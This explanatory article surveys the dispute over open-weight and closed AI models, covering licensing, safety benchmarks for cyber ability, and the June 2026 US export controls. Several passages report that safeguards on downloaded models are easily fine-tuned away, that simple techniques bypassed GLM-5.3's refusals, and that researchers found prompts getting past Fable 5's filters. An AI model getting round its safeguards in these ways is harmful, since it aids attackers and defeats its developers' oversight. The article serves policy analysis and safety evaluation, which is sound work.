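# Open-Culture and Library Advocates, AI Safety Researchers, and the Dispute over Access to AI

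## What do librarians, open-source advocates and AI safety researchers mean by openness?

Openness in artificial intelligence is the extent to which people outside the organisation that builds an AI model can obtain, study, change and share it. Libraries, open-source software groups and campaigners for access to knowledge generally want more of it. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it, and many of them think some models are too dangerous to put online for anyone to download. People who disagree about "open AI" are often answering different questions, partly because the word is also used in two arguments about copyright. One is about the books and websites that developers copy to train a model, and the other is about the text and images the model produces.

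### What each group set out to defend

For librarians, openness is mainly about readers. The American Library Association's *Core Values of Librarianship*, which the association's council adopted in January 2024, lists access, equity, intellectual freedom and privacy, public good, and sustainability. Access means that everyone in a community can get the information they need, whatever its format or technology. The association pairs privacy with intellectual freedom because it holds that people have a right to form their opinions free of surveillance. Preservation falls under sustainability, and the association's code of ethics also commits members to the free flow of information "to present and future generations". These values don't give readers the right to alter or republish a work, and a library can do nearly all of its job with books that remain under copyright.

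Programmers asked for more than that. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes two traditions. The Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985, argued on ethical grounds that people should control the software they use, so they must be free to run it for any purpose, study and change it, redistribute it, and share their changed versions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, defended much the same freedoms on the pragmatic grounds that open development is a better way to build software. OSI's definition of open source also rules out discrimination against people or fields of use. A licence that forbids using a program for weapons research is therefore not open source, however good the reasons for the restriction.

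Creative Commons did something similar for writing, music and pictures. *Open Minds* (2021), the organisation's anniversary interview with its founder, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, dates Creative Commons to December 2001 and its first licence to December 2002. An author who uses one of these licences keeps the copyright and tells everybody in advance what they may do with the work. Creative Commons has argued that a commons, unlike a free-for-all, needs shared rules that bind both contributors and reusers. The access-to-knowledge movement instead campaigns for legal limits on intellectual property, so that people can read, learn and share without depending on a rights holder's generosity.

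AI safety researchers started from the harm AI could cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include damage to labour markets and to human autonomy. The review recommends no policies, including on open models. The 2025 edition covered copyright, but the 2026 edition has a narrower scope that excludes it.

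Safety researchers have no founding principle against openness and judge a particular release by its likely consequences. That puts them closer to OSI's pragmatic tradition, in which good enough evidence of harm could in principle settle the matter, than to the free software tradition, in which control over one's own computing is a right and the harm would have to outweigh it. Librarians argue both from the rights of readers and from the benefits of an informed public. Better evidence might resolve the parts of the AI dispute that are about facts, but not the disagreement over how much weight a freedom deserves.

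### The parts of a model

To make a language model, a developer first collects training data, usually an enormous body of text, and writes code to clean and filter it. Training code then runs the model on passages from the data, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make the next prediction slightly better. The weights are finished after billions or trillions of words. Separate deployment code then loads them and uses them to answer questions. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can later change the model's behaviour and costs far less than training a model from scratch.

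The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reduces openness to training data, weights and code, and classifies a model by which of these outsiders can get. The taxonomy of AI openness in Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also includes computing power and system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before a user's text. Computing power matters because someone who has downloaded a model may still be unable to run it. The largest models that developers now give away need machines that few individuals or libraries own.

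A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, is a current example. A user sends text to a server and gets an answer back but never holds the weights. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, though its training data and code may stay secret. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was closed before it became open-weight. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that on 23 October 2026 people could use the model only through Moonshot's service, and that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes a model of 2.8 trillion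 parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People outside the company can now hold copies, which Moonshot cannot recall even if it switches off its own service.

Open-weight models also score close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The comparison covers only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

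The Open Source Initiative counts an AI system as open source only if its developers provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The terms must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers may hold back data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. Some open-source advocates think this exception is too generous. A current example of open-source AI is Olmicro, a set of five small language models from the US research institute Ai2. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, lists the weights, the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. Outsiders can look up what went into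 the models and rerun the training, which takes about a day for the smallest model on a single machine with eight processors.

The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth of Kimi's count, and Ai2 built the set for research on modest hardware. This difference in scale is fairly typical. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe OSI's definition requires. When politicians or journalists talk about powerful "open-source" models, they nearly always mean open-weight ones.

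Governments have tried to tidy up the vocabulary. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) described openness as a spectrum and proposed four labels:

- "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and deployment code, under a licence that restricts use.
- "Open Weights AI" comes with the same parts under an open-source licence.
- "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, or a detailed account of any data that the developer cannot share.
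- "Open Source AI with Open Data" adds all of the training data without exception.

The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the G7 ministers' text, notes that the ministers let developers withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, which is stricter than OSI's own rule. The ministers also use "open weights" more narrowly than most people do. For example, Lambert says Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that offer the model as a service and pass $20 million in revenue. Under the G7 labels, the model is only "Weights Available", though Lambert and nearly everyone else call it open-weight.

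For a business, that distinction can decide whether to build on a model. It matters little to a safety researcher worried about misuse, since somebody planning a cyberattack will ignore the licence. The Open Source AI label also doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that the definition neither enforces nor prevents responsible development, and calls the responsible development and use of AI "a separate conversation". If a very capable model met all of the definition's conditions, anyone could still obtain its weights.

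### Who may download, who may copy, who may reuse

Arguments about open AI run together three questions that have different answers and, mostly, different people deciding them.

The download question is who may have a model's weights. Developers now mostly decide this themselves, and the dispute is over whether governments should sometimes decide instead. Safety researchers concentrate on this question, but it also involves library values, which can support either side. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that an organisation running an open model can keep its data on its own machines, hold on to one version and work without an internet connection. These abilities serve privacy and preservation, which librarians value. Monitoring users for signs of abuse, one of the main safeguards on a closed model, is harder to reconcile with the library association's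 idea of reading free of surveillance. But the association's commitment to the public good could count against releasing a model that would help someone start an epidemic.

The training question is who may copy existing works to train a model or analyse them by computer. Copyright law governs this, and libraries have a direct stake because their researchers do such copying. In its statement on text and data mining, the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) asks for copyright exceptions that guarantee a right to mine any content a person can lawfully read. IFLA argues that licensing each source separately is unworkable because the sources are so many and so varied.

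The output question is who may reuse what a model produces. It again involves copyright, because someone has to settle whether anyone owns a machine's text. It also involves developers' terms of service. Those terms matter most to rival developers, who can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a practice called distillation.

A hospital librarian might want researchers to be able to run mining software across every journal the hospital subscribes to without asking each publisher for permission. The same librarian might oppose letting anyone download a model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen. These views don't conflict, because copying articles for analysis doesn't give anyone a weapon and the objection to the download has nothing to do with copyright. The librarian could also believe that everyone should be free to reuse any summary the model writes, or that they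 shouldn't, without contradicting either view.

People's positions are also often conditional. Molly White, a writer who supports free knowledge, wants people to stop walling off open material from AI developers, since a child who learns about carbon dioxide from a chatbot has still learned it. But White worries about uses that threaten open access itself. Her position is a conditional yes to the training question and doesn't address the download question.

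### People in both camps

Lawrence Lessig is prominent in the open movement: he founded Creative Commons and has sat on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In an interview for Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away with no sure means of defusing it. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk but worried about later ones. He also said that open-source AI projects were the only way AI would become accessible in the developing world, and that his worry would ease with measures such as off switches built into chips and safeguards that users cannot remove.

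The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes Lessig's argument that the benefits of releasing weights must be weighed against the risk of misuse: "At some point, that risk is clearly too great." Much then depends on where that point lies and whether anyone can recognise it in time. If the gap Raschka measured holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available for download about three months later.

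Supporters of open models want them for different reasons. Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo models, lists investors and large companies with commercial motives, scientists who need models they can examine, people who fear that a few firms will hold too much power, and people who think nobody should control such a technology. Lambert belongs with the scientists and gives safety as a reason for openness. In July 2026, the Open Source Initiative opposed American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models but granted that it was sensible to look for "a more mindful approach" to developing and releasing AI.

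AI experts are also divided over restriction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which they split even over whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that developers should release weights in tiers, sharing more capable models when they have demonstrated safety and withholding them when there is a credible threat of misuse.

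Some organisations take part on both sides. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reports that OSI's definition of Open Source AI was endorsed by Mozilla and by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full. The safety review by Bengio and colleagues lists EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, as an informal reviewer, and the Mozilla Foundation and Hugging Face as outside reviewers. Reviewing the draft gave people who build and share open models a chance to correct the evidence on AI risk before governments read it, though it did not commit them to the review's conclusions.

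## Why do AI safety researchers want to restrict access to some models?

Safety researchers start from a concern about what happens after a model is released, the same concern Lessig raised when he compared an open-weight model to a bomb with no sure means of defusing it. Most of their case follows from facts about model weights that few people dispute, but people disagree about whether any model now available is dangerous enough for the argument to matter.

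### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

If a company discovers that its closed model gives real help with making a nerve agent, it can retrain the model or switch it off, and the change reaches every user at once. If the model is open-weight, the company can publish a corrected version, but people can still use and share the old copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when the model has dangerous capabilities.

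Safeguards don't solve the problem, because anyone who has the weights can remove most of them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but more training can undo the refusals, and AISI considers this easy in many cases. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, often without standard tests detecting the change. Closed services also use separate programs to filter requests and answers, but a person running a downloaded model can leave these out. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, or to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but *Beyond the Binary* judges these methods to be at an early stage.

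Licences offer even less protection. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

The developer also can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers, or cut off their access to it. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut down accounts. The lack of monitoring on open-weight models protects the private reading that librarians defend, but it also means that nobody has good figures on how often people misuse these models.

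Publishing weights also gives the model to everyone at the same time. A company with a closed model can let hospitals and software makers use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get anything similar. The value of that head start depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Nothing in the argument so far is a reason to restrict very small models, such as Ai2's Olmicro set.

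### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI first made restricted access a public issue in February 2019, when it said it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It first published a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the caution a publicity stunt. The fear looks misplaced in hindsight, since GPT-2 was smaller than the largest Olmicro model, but OpenAI had to decide without that hindsight, and its decision delayed the full model by nine months.

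This kind of staged release still ends with the weights being public. In a 2022 paper, the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights indefinitely and lets people use or study the model under conditions. An ordinary user might get a text box, while an approved researcher might get deeper access to the model's workings. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-2's successor this way since 2020, so Shevlane was partly giving a safety rationale for a practice that also made commercial sense.

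In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, probably still the best-known academic case for restriction. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and most AI. But they argued that some models likely to arrive soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not open-source them, "at least not initially". They also looked for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny and a wider say in how AI develops. Seger hasn't become an opponent of open models, and in October 2026, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, said the clearest argument for them was to prevent a mass concentration of power.

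In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic staff, says those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

The Chinese company Z.ai chose a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a programme that first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public. It published them about two weeks later, which left little time to fix vulnerable software. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety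 consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

### How long is the head start?

Defenders have until open-weight models catch up with closed ones to prepare. AISI tried to measure this gap for cyberattacks, using two kinds of test.

It gave the models 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in programs and breaking into websites. A technical person with little security experience could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 typically need ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

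AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of roughly 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier, but stopped well short of a complete attack. The range of four to seven months comes from this result. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap in AISI's internal tests had been six to ten months.

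AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders and alarms, so a model that reached a given step there might not reach it inside a well-defended company. AISI may have slightly underrated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. At advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight.

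Other measures give different gaps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data to estimate the lag in general ability at four to eight months. Raschka's comparison a year later found a gap of 93 days. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend, but by any of them defenders have less than a year.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen, but the institute did not claim to know whether open-weight models would follow. Test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model that came before Z.ai's GLM-5.3, seemed to suggest they wouldn't for a while. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 in July on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit,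 a working means of attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. AISI's caution turned out to matter the following month, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues published their analysis on 29 September. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, somewhat reluctantly reports the results in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of how open-source programs run, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had both scored zero.

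The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance, so the models seem roughly equal on these tests. Both failed most of the time, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because an attacker can pay for more attempts.

Anthropic also had a researcher run GLM-5.3 on a local copy of a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is a single case, but in some ways it is stronger evidence of the model's ability than the benchmark scores, because nobody had published answers that the model could have learned in training.

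In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. How careful the Chinese lab was explains some of this. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. But a more careful lab still could not have run Anthropic's filters on other people's computers.

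Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence helps. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues note, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

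Irregular also found that some scores may be inflated because models remember public code from training. In a separate test, it planted bugs in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembering the original code helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, because it made the changes easier to spot. Irregular has seen closed models benefit from memory in the same way, so this could have inflated both models' scores in Anthropic's tests without changing how they compare.

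None of this evidence measures harm. Anthropic worked in isolated test environments against targets built for the tests, and Fasano and colleagues grant that defenders can use the same abilities. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights came out, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but not much evidence about the longer run, because victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used and no developer has logs to check. AISI also warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other areas, including biology, where many safety researchers expect the worst outcomes.

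### What safety researchers and governments have proposed

The mildest proposals restrict a model only after it passes a capability threshold, a level of performance on a dangerous task that triggers extra precautions. Several companies have voluntarily adopted thresholds, but each uses its own tests. *Beyond the Binary* illustrates the problem with a case from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated model that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't test for weapons knowledge, so DeepSeek's model may have been safe to release, but the public had no common standard for judging whether it was.

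Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a plan from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that would require developers to test advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research itself. The government could then block the release of a dangerous model.

Tiered release adds options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. For models over a threshold that are still valuable to science, *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model without downloading it. The vetted download is the weaker option because a single leak would make the weights public. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights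 of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

Export controls can act earlier, before a model is trained. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China partly to keep Chinese companies from training the strongest models at all, whether or not they would publish the weights. SiliconANGLE reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Export controls can also affect closed models, as they did in June 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable.

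The bluntest proposal is a ban, and in July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering one on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare relays a claim from one unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. A ban on business use would do little to prevent misuse, because it would restrict law-abiding firms without stopping criminals from downloading the same files. A ban on publishing weights would address misuse more directly, but an American ban would not reach most of the leading open-weight developers, who are in China.

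Some people would wait for harm before restricting any model. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that most bioterrorists are very ineffective, and that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that the first small AI-assisted attack would bring a government crackdown long before anyone could cause mass deaths.

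That could well happen, but a crackdown after the first attack could stop only later releases, and the attacker's model would still be in circulation. The argument also holds only if abilities grow in small steps from one release to the next. On Anthropic's 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 solved none and GLM-5.3 solved four about two months later. Four isn't many, and the tasks concerned software rather than pathogens, but the result is an example of an ability appearing between one open release and the next.

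### Amodei's July 2026 statement

As Washington debated Chinese models in late July, critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone can download the weights, since the worst case may be a model that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He also fears that people will use AI in cyber or biological attacks, and that models won't behave as their developers intended. He thinks open weights may carry more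 of these risks than closed models, for the reasons safety researchers usually give. He opposes a ban on use by American businesses because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He asks for three measures instead. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on companies that distil their rivals' models on an industrial scale. He also wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

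Amodei agreed with much of an industry letter that defended open weights that month, but not with its claim that openness helps safety. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers. Biology worries him most because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years. He says tests should settle such questions, and might show that open weights add no risk, or only a manageable amount. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he again called for rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

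### Would his conditions amount to a ban?

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology policy site Techdirt, thinks the denial is hollow. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that Amodei would leave open-weight models legal but ban the conditions that make good ones possible. His argument is mostly about distillation. Masnick argues that if testing catches dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He calls testing itself "obviously important" but fears that a legal mandate would become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, makes a similar complaint about regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

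Masnick has a point about misuse, but Amodei defends a crackdown on distillation mainly as a way to slow the Chinese government, which American safety tests cannot do. A reader may still dislike it as industrial policy. Whether it would cripple open-weight models depends on how much they rely on distillation. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that copying could explain Kimi K3's performance, and reports that Lambert largely agreed. If they are right, a crackdown would slow open-weight developers but not stop them.

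The worry about cost looks weaker, at least for the companies Amodei wants to cover. At AISI's prices, ten runs of GLM-5.2 through the simulated network would cost about $460 in computing. Designing good tests and paying lawyers costs far more, but a company that can train a model like GLM-5.3 can probably afford it, and Amodei would exempt small developers. Masnick's fear would come true if legislators set the threshold too low, or failed to raise it as ordinary models grew past it.

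A stronger version of the objection concerns what counts as passing, which Amodei's statement leaves open. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model have the same dangerous ability. The closed model's developer can cite its filters, its monitoring and its power to shut accounts. The open-weight model's developer can't rely on any of these, so a sensible examiner would test that model with its safeguards removed, and it would fail. The same rule would formally apply to both models but keep only the open-weight one from the public.

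Masnick is close to right about models above the threshold. Unless someone invents safeguards that users can't remove, mandatory testing with a power to block release would work as a ban on publishing those models' weights. He is wrong about models below it, which include nearly every open-weight model in use today. But open-weight models keep improving. If they trail closed models by four to seven months, the best of them will reach any fixed threshold within months of the first closed model to do so, and the number of prohibited models will then grow. Regulators could raise the threshold as defences improve. That seems workable for software, which people can patch, but much less so for biology.

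The plan also has to cover developers outside the United States. A US law could bar American websites from hosting weights that hadn't passed the tests, but people could still download them from servers elsewhere. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation on preventing biological weapons may be possible, since that is in China's interest too.

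## How do open-source and digital-rights groups answer the case for restriction?

Defenders of open weights mostly accept that a release is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls it irreversible, and its co-authors include people from the Open Source Initiative, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The dispute is over whether this permanence justifies restricting models. Some groups object on principle, because they regard publishing software as a form of speech. Others argue that restriction makes AI less safe, fails to stop dangerous people, or gives a few companies too much power.

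### Is publishing code a form of speech?

In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone putting it online, where foreigners could get it, needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1995 he sued the government with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

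The Ninth Circuit panel objected mainly to the licensing process, which let officials refuse a licence almost at will, with no firm deadline and little chance of court review. The judges did not hold that a government may never restrict software.

In June 2026, after the US government had cut off two of Anthropic's models, EFF argued that limits on AI models "implicate the same constitutional and speech concerns" as the old limits on encryption. It summed up the precedent as "code is speech." It also claimed that free expression requires access to the best tools, and that officials can easily abuse export controls imposed without clear standards.

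### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected security partners, while Fable 5 had much heavier filtering and went to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter was a directive to a single company, although EFF calls it an executive order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

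The Commerce Department was stretching its powers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department told companies that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. One rule Commerce invoked concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

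People still disagree about what prompted the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested could do the same exploit task, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight K2 series, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

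The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June a further letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models. This outcome fits Anthropic's account somewhat better than the alarming one, since a filter aimed at one technique would be a limited fix for a flaw that exposed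 everything.

The encryption precedent does not closely match this episode. The government obstructed Bernstein's attempt to publish his program. Anthropic had no plan to publish Fable 5's weights, and the controls stopped it from selling a service. The precedent would bear more directly on a law against publishing weights.

Even there, the government would have good replies. Judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads a model's trillions of numbers that way, although researchers do study them. Courts have also let governments restrict code because of what it does when it runs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it. Safety researchers can add that encryption mostly protects the person using it,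 while a model that writes exploits can hurt people who have never used it.

The precedent is more useful as a guide to procedure, on which EFF and Anthropic are fairly close. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". EFF allows that the real cyber risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations". A licensing law with published thresholds, deadlines and a right of appeal would address much of what the Ninth Circuit panel objected to, though it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks people should never need permission to publish software.

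### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns for open technology, argued in a federal consultation on open weights that openness allows scrutiny. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) compared open models with open-source software, which anyone can examine, so outsiders find and help repair flaws that its authors missed. They also argued that, with no binding rules on testing closed models, openness was the only form of transparency the public could rely on.

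Open-source security depends heavily on maintainers publishing a corrected version when someone finds a flaw, and on users installing it, which they have good reason to do because the flaw puts them at risk. Some faults in models can be fixed the same way. A clinic whose downloaded model gives wrong drug doses will want the corrected weights. But a criminal who uses a model to write exploits doesn't regard its willingness to help as a fault, and will keep the old copy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency that ran the consultation, drew a similar distinction in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It judged that security flaws that the people deploying a model don't want are easier to prevent than harms that they intend.

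Open weights also give outsiders less to read than source code does. Garcia and colleagues themselves liken publishing weights alone to giving away a finished program without its source code. Researchers have to find dangerous behaviour by experiment, and the fix is usually more training rather than a corrected line of code. NTIA adds that attacks developed on open weights sometimes work on closed models too, so this research can help attackers as well as defenders.

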